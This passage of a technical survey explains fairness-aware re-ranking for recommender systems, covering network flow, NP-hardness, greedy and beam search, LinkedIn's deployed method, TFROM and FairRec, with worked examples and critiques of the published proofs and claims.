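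Antikacioglu and Ravi (2017), in *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, apply this idea to a target number of recommendations for each item. Because the targets may be impossible to meet, their method first finds the smallest possible total deviation from them, then finds the highest-scoring lists with that deviation. They also tested a randomised greedy method, which favours items still below target. On MovieLens, with a matrix-factorisation base model and 50 candidates per user, the two methods reduced a standardised deviation from equal shares by similar amounts, from 0.823 to 0.658 with network flow and to 0.670 with the greedy method. But the share of recommended items that users had rated well in held-out data fell from 43.3% to 41.4% with network flow and to 26.9% with the greedy method. A heuristic can therefore be a poor choice when an exact method is available.

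The same network can handle quotas for providers with several items if the pipes from each provider's items meet at a junction before the exit. It can also handle rank-weighted relevance if each place in each user's list has its own junction. But Antikacioglu and Ravi expect this version to need too much computation in most settings, because it multiplies the number of user-item pipes by the length of the list.

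### What makes re-ranking hard

The commission example contains the knapsack problem, in which a traveller chooses objects with different values and weights to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. In re-ranking terms, each object becomes a user with one place to fill and two candidates. One candidate has the object's value as its score and the same weight as the object, and the other has zero for both. With a cap on total weight across the lists, finding the best lists is the same as packing the bag. Because the knapsack problem is NP-hard, so is re-ranking with arbitrary weights. The general form, in which each user gets one of many possible lists, is a multiple-choice knapsack problem.

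This hardness is fairly mild. The bound on fractional entries still applies, so the solution to the relaxed problem is close to the optimum when many users share a few limits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can find the exact answer by recording the best score for every possible total weight. If all the weights are equal, sorting is enough.

Overlapping groups are a more serious problem. Suppose a list may contain at most one comedy, one crime film and one romance, and the candidates are a crime comedy, a romantic comedy and a crime romance. Any two of them share a genre, so only one can appear. The relaxed problem allows half of each film, or 1.5 films in total, and the rounding argument for networks fails because each film counts towards two limits. *A new system-wide diversity measure for recommendations with efficient algorithms* (2018) reduces its problem to network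 flow only if the item categories and the user types do not overlap.

Celis and colleagues prove that when a single ranking has a cap on each property and items can have three or more properties, even deciding whether any complete ranking satisfies the caps is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem in which one must choose, from many teams of three people, n teams no two of which share a member. Each team becomes an item and each person becomes a property, with at most one item allowed per property. A valid ranking of n items then corresponds to a solution of the team problem. They leave the case of two properties per item open.

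The problem stays hard even when the caps are relaxed. For any fixed factor, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where the caps can be met from cases where every ranking exceeds at least one cap by more than that factor. Celis and colleagues give a fast approximation for cases where enough suitable items are available for every place. With at most Δ properties per item, it achieves at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value and exceeds each cap by at most a factor of two. For three properties per item, this guarantees only a fifth of the optimum, and a cap of five in a list of ten has no effect once doubled. They expect better results in practice because the worst cases require valuable items with many properties.

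Network flow solves the problem exactly when each item has only one property, even with both minimums and caps. When properties overlap, another exact method is practical if there are few distinct combinations. Items with the same combination always appear in score order, so this method only has to record how many items of each combination it has used. For a list of ten and two yes-or-no attributes, there are four combinations and 1,001 possible sets of counts. Three attributes give 43,758 sets, and four give about 5.3 million. In *Optimal Fair Ranking*, Parletta and Napoli therefore judge the method impractical beyond two or three properties.

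NDCG causes a different problem, because the value of an item depends on what else is in the list. The shopper in the first section had candidates A to E in score order. If D is relevant, it adds 0.50 to the sum behind NDCG in the list A, B, D, but 0.63 in the list A, D, E. No fixed bonus for D is right for both lists, so sorting may miss the best one.

An exact method is still fast with a penalty on the signed NDCG gap. Each user's list remains independent, so a program can go through the candidates in score order and record the best value for each number of items chosen so far. That number determines the next item's place. For 100 candidates and ten places, the program records about 1,000 values per user. A strict cap on the gap is harder because it links the lists and brings back unequal weights.

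### How an exact solver searches

Programs such as Gurobi and HiGHS can solve integer programs exactly, if they have enough time. Their main method is branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot contain a better answer. In the commission example, the relaxed score of 4.55 is an upper bound on the score of any real lists. Rounding up gives real lists with a score of 4.5. The optimality gap is the difference between the bound and the best score found so far, usually divided by that best score. Here it is about 1.1%.

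To close the gap, the solver branches on the fractional choice, whether user 2 gets D:

- Without D for user 2, the relaxed optimum is 4.5. This branch cannot beat the lists already found, so the solver discards it.
- With D for user 2, the relaxed optimum is 4.53, with a fraction of C for user 1. Branching again gives 4.5 if user 1 gets C and 4.4 otherwise.

No branch can exceed 4.5, so the rounded lists are optimal. The solver proved this without checking all 216 possible outcomes, but in bad cases the number of branches can grow exponentially.

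Solvers also use heuristics to find good solutions early, which lets them discard more branches. *What's in a Query* (2025), which uses Gurobi for fair ranking, also mentions presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. If the solver stops early, its answer may not be optimal, but unlike an ordinary heuristic, it also provides the gap, which limits how much better any other answer could be.

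This makes solvers useful for testing faster methods. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) used the HiGHS solver to find the smallest departure from the original ranking that would meet the fairness rule, then compared its quick method against that minimum. It allowed HiGHS 180 seconds per problem and an optimality gap of 0.1%. On the 542 problems solved within these limits, the quick method's departure was at most 1.31 times the smallest possible.

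### Published claims of hardness

Papers on fair re-ranking often justify heuristics by calling their problem NP-hard, but the arguments are sometimes weak. Writing a problem as an integer program does not make it hard, since many easy problems can be written as one too.

Li and colleagues call their program with the user-gap cap NP-complete but give no proof. Strictly, NP-complete applies to yes-or-no questions, and the usual term for optimisation problems is NP-hard. Their version with F1 has unequal weights because users have different numbers of relevant items. If a test held back one purchase from every user, the gap would depend only on the total number of hits in each group. Sorting swaps would then give the best score for each pair of totals, and a program could check every pair. The general case resembles the knapsack problem and may be NP-hard, but its relaxation leaves at most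 one user's list undecided.

Li and colleagues also say they use "fast heuristics", which is misleading because a footnote names Gurobi, a solver that can prove a solution is optimal. The footnote does not give the optimality gap when the solver stopped. If the gap was close to zero, the accuracy that active users lost in the experiments came from the fairness rule and the labels, and a better search would not have prevented the loss.

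Naghiaei and colleagues describe their problem with penalties as NP-hard, then present a polynomial-time method that they say solves it optimally. Both claims can be true only if P = NP. The method is optimal if each item contributes a fixed amount to the fairness terms. In that case, relaxing the problem works equally well, because without shared limits the relaxed solution has no fractional entries. However, the paper measures fairness to users by NDCG. Sorting is exact for the algorithm's fixed item values, but not necessarily for the NDCG of the finished lists.

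*TFROM* argues that its re-ranking problem is hard by treating it as a knapsack problem, with list length as the capacity. But every item takes up one place, and a knapsack problem with equal weights is easy. The reduction also runs in the wrong direction, since expressing re-ranking as a knapsack problem shows only that re-ranking is no harder than the knapsack problem. A proof of hardness must express the knapsack problem as re-ranking. The problem may well be hard for other reasons, because *TFROM* aims for both equal NDCG among users and fair rank-weighted exposure among providers.

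One version of Seputis and colleagues' allocation problem maximises average user utility while giving each producer a minimum number of appearances. This is a network-flow problem, so it can be solved efficiently, although they call the allocation problem NP-hard because it is an integer program. The flow argument does not cover their other objectives, which protect the worst-off user or the worst-off groups. Relaxation still did well in a test with 500 users and 500 producers that included group protection. Choosing each user's K largest relaxed values matched the exact solver's average utility to two decimal places, at 0.95 for lists of ten, with no reported constraint breaches. Random rounding was less reliable, giving about 1% of users too few items and another 1% too many.

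Size can still rule out an exact solution. Seputis and colleagues found Gurobi efficient at moderate scales, while methods running on graphics processors were about 1.5 times as fast on larger problems but sometimes violated the constraints. A shop that emails everyone recommendations can optimise all the lists together, but a shop that responds to visitors as they arrive has to fill each list before it knows who will come next. Sorting with a fixed bonus works in both cases. However, to meet an exact quota with the smallest score loss, the second shop would need to know its future visitors' scores, which a solver can't provide.

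## How do greedy methods build a fair list for one user?

A greedy method fills a list one place at a time. At each place, it gives every remaining candidate a score that combines preference and fairness, picks the candidate with the highest score, and never changes that choice later.

```
list = empty
repeat K times:
    for each candidate v not yet in the list:
        value(v) = preference score of v
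                   + fairness gained by adding v to the list
    add the candidate with the highest value
    update the counts for its group or provider
```

The advantage of this loop is that the fairness term can depend on what the list already contains. For example, an item from a small seller can get a large bonus while the list has no such item, and no bonus after one has been added. If the fairness term never changed, the loop would give the same list as adding a fixed bonus and sorting.

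The loop is fast. With 100 candidates and ten places, it calculates 955 values, and in general it calculates at most N × K. If the fairness term depends only on an item's group, the method can sort each group once by score and then compare only the best remaining item from each. With four groups, it then calculates at most 40 values for a list of ten.

### A bonus for providers not yet in the list

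Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, aim to fit as many providers as possible into each user's list. They adapt a web-search method that tries to cover the different meanings of an ambiguous query. For user u and the partial list S, the value of candidate v is

$$s(u,v)+\lambda\,\tau_u\sum_{d\,\in\,D_v\setminus D_S} w_d.$$

Here s(u,v) is the preference score. $D_v$ is the set of providers of v, and $D_S$ is the set of providers with an item already in the list, so the sum includes only providers that v would add. $w_d$ is the weight of provider d, which is the same for all providers by default. The operator sets λ, the overall importance of fairness.

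The factor $\tau_u$ is the user's tolerance for diversity. If I(d|u) is the share of the user's past ratings that went to provider d, then

$$\tau_u=-\sum_d I(d\mid u)\log I(d\mid u).$$

This quantity, called entropy, is zero for someone who has used only one provider and largest for someone who has used all of them equally.

The shopper in the first section had candidates A (0.91), B (0.88) and C (0.80) from a large seller, and D (0.78) and E (0.60) from a small one. With λ = 0.4 and natural logarithms, the final list depends on the shopper's history:

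| Past ratings, large : small seller | Tolerance | Bonus for a new seller | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.69 | 0.14 | A, D, B |
| 90 : 10 | 0.33 | 0.07 | A, B, D |
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |

In the top row, the small seller's bonus raises D's score to 0.92, so D takes second place ahead of B. Both sellers are then in the list, so neither gets a bonus in the last round and B takes third place. The bottom row shows a weakness of the design. A shopper may have bought only from the large seller because the system never showed anything else, but the formula treats this history as a lack of interest in other sellers.

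Liu and Burke tested the method by choosing ten items from 100 candidates. They set λ so that NDCG fell by 5%, then measured how many providers the average list included. With a matrix-factorisation base model on FilmTrust, a set of film ratings, the number rose from 4.5 of ten providers to 6.5, or to 6.9 when every user had the same tolerance. On MovieLens, it rose from 4.4 to 7.0, or to 7.2 with the same tolerance for every user.

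Personalisation had little chance of helping in these tests because the datasets don't name providers. Liu and Burke assigned films to ten invented providers at random, so a user's history with a provider was no evidence of taste. Their data from Kiva, a charity through which people lend to small businesses, allows a better comparison because it treats eight real regions as the providers. On that data, re-ranking raised the average number of regions in a list from 2.7 to between 5.5 and 5.6, with almost no difference between the two versions. Oceania had 2% of the loans on offer but only 0.2% of the base model's recommendations, and re-ranking raised that share.

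The bonus disappears after a provider's first item, so a list with nine items from one seller and one from another counts as covering both. Liu and Burke also point out that the method does not account for the size of each provider's catalogue or keep a record of earlier lists. A provider left out of one user's list gets no compensation in the next.

### How close greedy comes to the best list

A greedy list is guaranteed to be worth at least a fixed fraction of the best list if the list's length is the only restriction and the objective meets two conditions. First, adding an item must never lower the list's value. Second, the objective must have diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more value to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it.

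Let f be the value of a list, with zero for an empty one, and let O be the best list of K items. Suppose greedy has so far built S. Adding everything in O to S would bring the value to at least f(O). Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each item of O to S on its own must sum to at least f(O) − f(S), so one of these K items gains at least a Kth of that. Greedy takes the item with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap. After K steps,

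$$f(S_K)\ \ge\ \left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{K}\right]f(O)\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)f(O)\approx 0.63\,f(O).$$

For a list of ten the guarantee is 65%.

Liu and Burke's objective meets these conditions as long as preference scores are not negative. If each item has just one provider, greedy finds the best list. A provider's top item adds its score plus the bonus, and its later items add only their scores, so the gains from each provider never increase. Taking the K largest gains overall is therefore optimal.

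A greedy method can miss the best list when items have several providers. Suppose a user likes three songs equally, the list has room for two, and covering each artist earns the same bonus. The first song credits artists 1, 2 and 3, the second credits 4, 5 and 6, and the third credits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third song first because it covers the most artists, and adding either of the others brings the total to only five. The first and second songs together cover all six.

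The guarantee does not cover a penalty on the absolute gap between two groups' exposure, because adding an item can widen the gap and lower the list's value. It also does not cover strict requirements about who must appear.

### Limits at every position

LinkedIn's recruiting product searches for people: a recruiter enters some criteria, and the system ranks the members who meet them. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, give each group a, such as a gender, a target share $p_a$. Its count must stay close to that share in the first k places, for every k:

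$$\lfloor p_a k\rfloor\ \le\ \text{count}_k(a)\ \le\ \lceil p_a k\rceil.$$

The brackets round down on the left and up on the right. A group with a target of 40% must have at least one of the first three places and two of the first five.

The three greedy variants all start by checking whether some group will miss its minimum unless it gets the current place. If so, that group's best remaining candidate takes it. Otherwise, the choice is among groups still below their maximum:

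- DetGreedy takes the candidate with the highest score.
- DetCons, the conservative variant, picks the group whose minimum will next rise soonest. It calculates this deadline as $\lceil p_a k\rceil/p_a$, which can be a fraction.
- DetRelaxed rounds the deadlines up to whole positions, then chooses the best-scoring candidate among the groups with the earliest one.

With targets of 40%, 35% and 25%, the groups' first deadlines are 2.5, 2.86 and 4. DetCons gives first place to the 40% group, whose deadline is earliest. DetRelaxed rounds the deadlines up, which ties the first two groups at 3, so it gives first place to the better candidate from those two groups.

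DetGreedy can run into trouble when there are four groups, as an example from Geyik and colleagues shows:

| Group | Target share | Score of best candidate | Must appear by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.1 | place 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 | place 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.3 | place 10 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | place 10 |

The greedy method fills the first two places from groups 4 and 3. Groups 1 and 2 then both need third place, so one must miss its minimum. This cannot happen with two or three groups, because the maximums stop any group from taking enough places to cause it.

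DetCons and DetRelaxed avoid the trap by starting with groups 1 and 2, but they don't place group 4's candidate until fifth, although an order beginning 4, 2, 1 would also satisfy every limit. DetConstSort, which Geyik and colleagues prove always meets the minimums, finds this order. It adds a candidate only when a group's minimum rises, then moves that candidate up past lower-scoring ones until a further move would push another candidate past its deadline. Group 4's candidate moves up to first place. Group 3's stops at sixth, because moving it higher would push another group's second candidate past its deadline of fifth place.

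Geyik and colleagues could not prove that DetCons and DetRelaxed always meet the minimums, but work on elections appears to show that they do. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) describes Balinski and Young's method for assigning seats in the US House of Representatives one by one, which keeps each state's total between its exact share rounded down and rounded up. DetCons picks groups by the same rule. DetRelaxed differs only in how it orders groups due by the same whole-numbered place, and swapping two such groups cannot make either miss its deadline. Both variants should therefore meet the minimums for any number of groups, if each group has enough candidates.

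When there are two groups and only one has minimums, a greedy method also achieves the best possible quality. *FA\*IR* (2017) proves this for its own method, showing that both its selection and its ordering are optimal among rankings that meet the minimums and keep each group in score order.

None of these results limits how far a strong candidate can drop in the ranking. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (2020) proposes a guarantee that would, for example, keep the original top five within the new top ten, and notes that methods with minimums at every prefix don't provide such a guarantee. The LinkedIn methods also need separate groups, so an operator who wants fairness by age has to divide ages into bands. *Fair Bubble Sort* points out that this discards the differences within each band.

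### LinkedIn's simulations and online test

Geyik and colleagues simulated a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. Each task had random target shares, 100 candidates per group with random scores, and a list of 100 to fill. DetGreedy missed more minimums as the number of groups rose above three, while the other methods missed none. But DetGreedy had the highest NDCG, and DetConstSort scored slightly higher than DetCons and DetRelaxed.

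The NDCG figures used the scores themselves as relevance, so they do not measure held-out accuracy. Every group's scores also came from the same distribution, and re-ranking would probably lower NDCG more if one group tended to score lower than the others.

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for the live product, which is simple and safe for an attribute with as few values as gender. The target for each search was the gender mix of all members who met the recruiter's criteria. The system re-ranked once after a first model scored the matching members and again after a second model scored the shortlist. The first re-ranking kept the shortlist from excluding people needed for the second.

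The online test ran for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results:

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches meeting every minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worst-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | within 1% of original |
| Messages with a positive reply | – | within 1% of original |

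Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. The averages mean that the worst-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share before re-ranking and 99% after. The remaining 5% of searches may have had too few candidates of one gender, since the guarantee requires enough of each. Neither message count changed by a statistically significant amount. LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the product worldwide.

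This is strong evidence that representative lists did not put recruiters off. But the published totals do not break messages down by gender, so they don't show whether the group that moved up the lists heard from more recruiters. The system also inferred members' gender, so a list that is balanced by inferred gender may not be balanced by actual gender. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) examines how inference errors affect DetConstSort. It describes DetConstSort as the algorithm LinkedIn deployed, although Geyik and colleagues report deploying DetGreedy.

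### Getting stuck, and ways out

A greedy method can fail even when the rule applies only to the finished list. Suppose a list of two must contain one item with attribute X and one with attribute Y:

| Candidate | Attribute | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| a | neither | 0.9 |
| b | X | 0.7 |
| c | Y | 0.6 |

The greedy method picks a first and then cannot complete a valid list, because the one remaining place cannot satisfy both requirements. The list b, c is valid and has a total score of 1.3.

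Look-ahead prevents this mistake by checking, before each choice, that the remaining places can still satisfy the rule. Choosing item a would leave one place for two requirements, so the method rejects it and takes b, then c. If each item belongs to at most one group and the rule sets only minimums, the check is simple and the result is optimal. An operator would get the same list by reserving places for each group's best items and filling the rest by score.

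Overlapping groups make an exact check much harder, as Celis and colleagues showed for caps on a single ranking. In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, Cai (2026) considers candidates with tied scores and asks whether any k of them satisfy limits for every group. With many groups, this question is NP-hard. Even if k is fixed and the number of groups grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of candidates n, standard conjectures imply that no method can run much faster than order $n^k$, which is about as slow as trying every combination. Cai finds that the problem is manageable when both k and the number of groups are small enough.

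A check can use less computation by relying on an optimistic estimate of the finished ranking's quality. Healy (2024), in *CO\*IR*, sets a minimum quality for each ranking. The method fills each place with the item that has had the least attention relative to its relevance, provided the ranking could still reach the minimum if the most relevant remaining items took all the later places. If the chosen item is itself among the most relevant, the check may count it twice, once in its own place and once among the later ones. It then overestimates the finished ranking's quality and can let the ranking fall below the minimum.

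Backtracking lets the method undo a choice. When it gets stuck after taking item a, it removes a, tries b, and then finds c. A complete backtracking search will find a valid list if one exists, but it may take far too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100.

Beam search limits this work by keeping only the best B partial lists at each place, where B is called the beam width. It extends all of them to fill the next place, then again keeps the best B. With a width of two, the search in the example starts with the partial lists a and b, and b leads to the valid answer. If the example had another item with a score of 0.8 and neither attribute, that item would push b out of the beam and the search would fail. Look-ahead would prevent this by removing dead ends before the search compares scores.

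*Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) compares greedy and beam search on an objective that takes the usefulness of a ranking and subtracts the absolute gap between two groups' average relevance-weighted exposure. Greedy search is short-sighted here because it computes the gap from a partial ranking, and later items might close it.

One test used generated rankings of eight items, few enough to check all 40,320 possible orders. Greedy came close to the best result when usefulness had more than half the weight, but fell behind as fairness gained weight. Beam search stayed closer to the best result, and a width of four worked best. On rankings of ten people from COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, beam search again did better when fairness had more weight, and the two methods were similar otherwise. Beam search takes little extra time. After sorting, greedy takes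 time proportional to the number of items, m, and beam search takes time proportional to m·B·log B, where B is the beam width.

### Batches that arrive over time

Many employers receive job applications in batches and must rank each batch before seeing the next. *Online Post-Processing In Rankings For Fair Utility Maximization* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) limits the difference in average exposure between any two groups, counted over all batches so far. The limit applies after every batch, and the re-ranker cannot change earlier rankings. The researchers compared two fixed rules with a trained policy.

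Fair Queues sorts each group by relevance into its own queue. It fills each place with the most relevant of the people at the front of the queues, unless a look-ahead check finds that the batch could then no longer end within the limit. An exact check might have to try every possible order, so the method tests only one completion, in which each remaining place goes to the group expected to end up with the least exposure. The method may therefore rule out some good choices that a different completion would have allowed.

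Greedy Fair Swap starts with the original ranking and finds the groups with the most and the least exposure. It takes the highest-placed member of the least-exposed group who ranks below someone from the most-exposed group, then swaps that person with the nearest member of the most-exposed group above them. It repeats this until the ranking meets the limit.

Both rules intervene only when the exposure gap would otherwise exceed the limit, so the gap tends to stay just under it. If the next batch has many strong candidates from the group that already has the most exposure, the rules must push them down, which lowers NDCG substantially. A better policy might reduce the gap further before such a batch arrives.

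The trained policy, L2SQ, is meant to learn when to do this. It uses the same queues and look-ahead as Fair Queues, but a small neural network chooses the queue. Its training method, learning to search, tries each permitted queue at a given place, then fills the rest of the batch and the next three batches using a mixture of Fair Queues and the current network. The network is then trained to choose the queue that led to the highest average NDCG.

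In tests on sequences of 25 batches, all three methods kept the exposure gap within the limit. On artificial data in which two of four groups had much lower scores, L2SQ had the highest NDCG. On four real datasets (credit applicants, Airbnb listings, Stack Exchange answers and résumés), the fixed rules did better. Groups in these datasets had similar scores, so planning ahead had little benefit.

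Gupta and colleagues then altered the real scores to make the groups differ more. L2SQ did better than the fixed rules on the Stack Exchange and résumé data, where it did keep the gap well below the limit, but was hard to distinguish from them on the other two datasets. In further artificial tests, its advantage shrank again when the groups' scores became very different. The evidence for training a policy therefore comes from data that the researchers generated or altered, so an operator would have good reason to try a fixed rule first.

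## How are the lists of many users re-ranked together?

Whether a small provider needs a place in one user's list depends on how often it appears in everyone else's lists. In the three-user example, if the small providers' items C and D must each appear at least once, user 3 can keep A and B as long as user 1 sees C and user 2 sees D. If user 1 keeps B instead, C has to go to someone who likes it much less.

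A fixed bonus, as used by Naghiaei and colleagues, does not account for the link between users' lists. Network flow handles this link exactly if the fairness rule concerns only how many times each item appears. Heuristics are more useful when exposure depends on rank, when users must share the loss fairly, or when users arrive one at a time.

### TFROM's ceiling on exposure

*TFROM* gives each provider a target share of all available exposure. With m users and K places per list, the total exposure is

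$$E=m\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

The operator chooses between two targets. The uniform target divides E in proportion to the number of items each provider offers. The quality-weighted target divides it in proportion to the sum of all users' preference scores for each provider's items.

The offline version suits occasions such as a mass email, when the system needs everyone's list at once:

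1. It fills first place in every list, then second place in every list, and so on.
2. It takes users in any order for first place. After that, it starts with the users whose lists have kept the most quality, because they should bear more of the loss.
3. On each turn, it goes down the user's candidates in score order and takes the first one whose provider would stay within its target. If there is none, it leaves a gap.
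4. At the end, it fills each gap with an item from the provider that has the least exposure so far.

In the three-user example, let A and B come from a large seller and C and D from a small one. Total exposure is 4.89, so each seller's target is 2.45. If the users go in the order 1, 2, 3, the first two get A in first place. A third first place would take the large seller over its target, so user 3 gets D. In second place, user 2 gets D and user 1 gets C. Neither seller then has room for user 3, so the last step gives that place to the large seller, which has less exposure. Starting with user 3 gives a different result:

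| | Order 1, 2, 3 | Quality | Order 3, 2, 1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A, C | 0.96 | C, A | 0.90 |
| User 2 | A, D | 0.95 | A, D | 0.95 |
| User 3 | D, A | 0.65 | A, D | 0.80 |

Quality means NDCG computed with preference scores instead of relevance labels. Both orders give the large seller 2.63 of exposure and the small seller 2.26, but user 3 gets a much worse list under the first order.

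The printed pseudocode for the last step never updates the lowest exposure found so far, so code that follows it exactly would fill each gap with the user's lowest-scored remaining item.

### TFROM for users who arrive one at a time

The online version builds a list whenever a user arrives. Each time, it recalculates the total exposure and the targets, then compares them with the exposure each provider has accumulated. It fills gaps in the list with the user's highest-scored remaining items, whoever provides them, because correcting all the unfairness in one list could ruin that list.

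When few users have arrived, the targets are too small to cover even the lowest place, so every place is a gap and the user gets an ordinary list. *TFROM* describes the change from this stage to normal operation as natural, but the procedure has an odd effect during this change. Suppose a shop has 100 providers of equal size and shows lists of ten. The first six users get ordinary lists. For the seventh, each target is 0.32, which covers eighth place and below but nothing higher. The procedure therefore puts the user's best matches from providers not yet shown in the last three places, and fills the first seven with the best of the rest.

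The online version also records each user's average quality but does not use this record to choose items. Nothing in the procedure protects users who have already lost the most.

### What TFROM's theorems prove

*TFROM* includes a theorem that no algorithm can change the original lists without lowering their quality. This follows from its quality measure, which gives the original list a perfect score of 1, so any other list must score lower unless some items have tied preference scores. The theorem does not cover held-out accuracy, which re-ranking can raise.

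Another theorem holds that when quality falls from its best level, fairness among users stays the same or gets worse. This too is true by construction, because *TFROM* measures unfairness among users by the variance of their quality. Every user's quality starts at 1, so the variance starts at zero and cannot go lower.

The last theorem says that making exposure fairer to providers never improves fairness among users, but this is only true of the first step away from the original lists. A later step can improve both. Suppose two users have identical scores and only one of them sees a small provider's item. Showing it to the other user as well gives the small provider more exposure and makes the quality of the two users' lists equal again.

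### How TFROM performed

*TFROM* reports tests on three datasets:

| Data | Users | Items | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrip, Shanghai–Seoul flights, 2017–2020 | 3,814 | 6,006 kinds of ticket | airlines |
| Google reviews of Californian businesses | 3,335 | 4,927 businesses | one per business |
| Amazon clothing, shoes and jewellery | 1,851 | 7,538 products | 161 invented sellers |

The Amazon data did not name sellers, so the researchers grouped products at random into sellers with 1 to 100 items each. For the Google data with lists of ten, the uniform target for each business is about as much exposure as it would get from appearing first in three lists, regardless of its popularity.

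The paper compares TFROM with the ordinary lists, random choices from them, a rule that always picks the provider with the least exposure, FairRec (explained below) and the integer program from *Equity of Attention*. The offline tests measured recommendation quality by preference scores, not held-out accuracy. TFROM lost less than 10% of this quality "in most cases" and spread exposure much more evenly than the ordinary lists did. The quality-weighted version lost more when lists were short.

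The integer program's lists were hardly fairer than the ordinary lists in quality-weighted fairness. *TFROM* suggests that filtering the candidates beforehand may have left the program too few alternatives. The program also solves a different problem from TFROM's, so the comparison does not show how far TFROM's lists fall short of the best possible ones.

FairRec did poorly on fairness between providers in these tests, plausibly because it protects individual items and counts all positions in a list equally, while the tests added up rank-weighted exposure for each provider. The measure is also questionable. *TFROM* defines uniform fairness as exposure in proportion to catalogue size, but describes measuring it by the variance of providers' total exposure. On the Amazon data, lists that met the definition exactly would still have a high variance, because some sellers have up to a hundred times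 as many items as others.

The online tests used a random sequence of requests, averaging ten per user. The uniform target now reduced quality more than the quality-weighted one did, because it forced poorly matched items into individual lists. Differences in quality among users grew at first and then shrank. The early growth is weak evidence about the method, because users who had not yet received a list were counted as having zero quality.

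### FairRec: reserve places, then take turns

FairRec sets a minimum exposure for each provider, while TFROM sets a maximum. Patro et al. (2020) introduced FairRec, and Biswas, Patro and colleagues extended it in *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms* (2021). They treat each item as a separate provider. They also deliberately leave preference scores out of the provider's target because, if the scores favour popular items, exposure in proportion to them repeats the original inequality. The same objection applies to TFROM's quality-weighted target.

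With n items in the catalogue, FairRec reserves

$$\ell=\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha mK}{n}\right\rfloor$$

copies of each item, where α is the operator's setting between 0 and 1. It then puts the users in an arbitrary order. On each turn, a user gets the highest-scored item that is not already in the list and still has a reserved copy. This first phase ends when the copies run out or a user has nothing left to take. In the second phase, the turns continue with the next user, copies are unlimited, and everyone's list fills up with the best remaining items.

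In the three-user example with α = 1, FairRec reserves one copy of each item. If user 1 goes first and user 2 second, they take A and B, which leaves D for user 3. User 1 then takes the last reserved copy, C. In the second phase, users 2 and 3 both add A. The total score is 4.2, although lists that meet the same minimum can score 4.5. The result depends on the order:

| Order of users | Who sees both A and B | Total score |
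|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1 | user 3 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1 | user 2 | 4.2 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 2 | user 1 | 4.0 |

The user in the middle always avoids the small providers' items, so the total is highest when user 3, who likes those items least, is in the middle.

### What FairRec guarantees to providers

FairRec guarantees ℓ places to all but at most K items, and at least one place to each of the rest. The exceptions arise because the first phase can end early if a user's list already contains every item with copies left, and that list has at most K items.

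Biswas and colleagues also prove a sharper limit, that at most a fraction ℓ/(m + 1) of items fall short. Their Google data covers 11,172 users and 855 New York businesses. With lists of 20 and α = 1, each business has 261 reserved places, and at most 19 businesses can fall short. With α = 0.5, each has 130 reserved places, and at most nine businesses can.

Rounding ℓ down can reduce the guarantee to zero. The data from Last.fm, a music service, has 1,892 users and 17,632 artists. For lists of nine, an equal share is 0.97 places per artist, so FairRec reserves nothing and produces ordinary lists. For lists of ten, the share is 1.07, so FairRec reserves a place for every artist, which takes up 93% of all places. An operator with a large catalogue could therefore make the rule much stricter by adding one place to each list.

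### The limit on envy

FairRec's fairness standard for users comes from research on dividing goods. User A envies user B if B's list has a higher total preference score for A than A's own list does. FairRec guarantees that removing one item from B's list would eliminate any such envy.

The proof for the first phase compares the picks of two users, one earlier in the order than the other. The later user makes their first pick before the earlier user makes their second, so the later user values their own first pick at least as much as the earlier user's second. The same holds for the later user's second pick and the earlier user's third, and so on. Only the earlier user's first pick has no counterpart, and removing it ends the later user's envy. The earlier user does not envy the later one because they pick before the later user in every round.

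The published proof assumes that, in the second phase, users value their own new items at least as much as anyone else's. This assumption can fail when, for example, two users both like X best and Y second, and FairRec has reserved one copy of each. The first user takes X and the second takes Y. In the second phase, the first user takes Y and the second takes X, so the first user gets the worse new item.

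The guarantee still holds, but the proof is different. Let t be the value to a user of the least valuable item they took in the second phase, and let p be the number of items in their finished list worth at least t to them. These must be the user's p best items in the catalogue, since otherwise the user could have taken something better. The user's other items all come from the first phase, and by the comparison of picks, they match all but at most p + 1 of another user's items. Removing one of those unmatched items leaves at most p, which together cannot be worth more to the user than their own p best.

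The guarantee still allows one user to do noticeably worse than another, because the item removed could be the best in the other list. It also relies on preference scores, which may be least accurate for users with short histories.

### FairRec+

FairRec+ (FairRecPlus in the paper) adds exchanges to the first phase. After each round, it draws an arrow from every user to each user they envy. If the arrows form a loop, each user in it receives the next user's list. Once no loops remain, users go before anyone they envy in the next round.

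In the example with the order 1, 2, 3, the users hold A, B and D after the first round. User 3 envies both others and goes first in the next round, but only C is left. User 1 now prefers user 3's list, C and D, to A, and user 3 prefers A, so they exchange lists. After the second phase, users 2 and 3 each have both A and B, and the total score rises from 4.2 to 4.3. An implementation must also exchange the records of which items each user has. The printed pseudocode omits this step, so in this example it would recommend A to user 3 twice.

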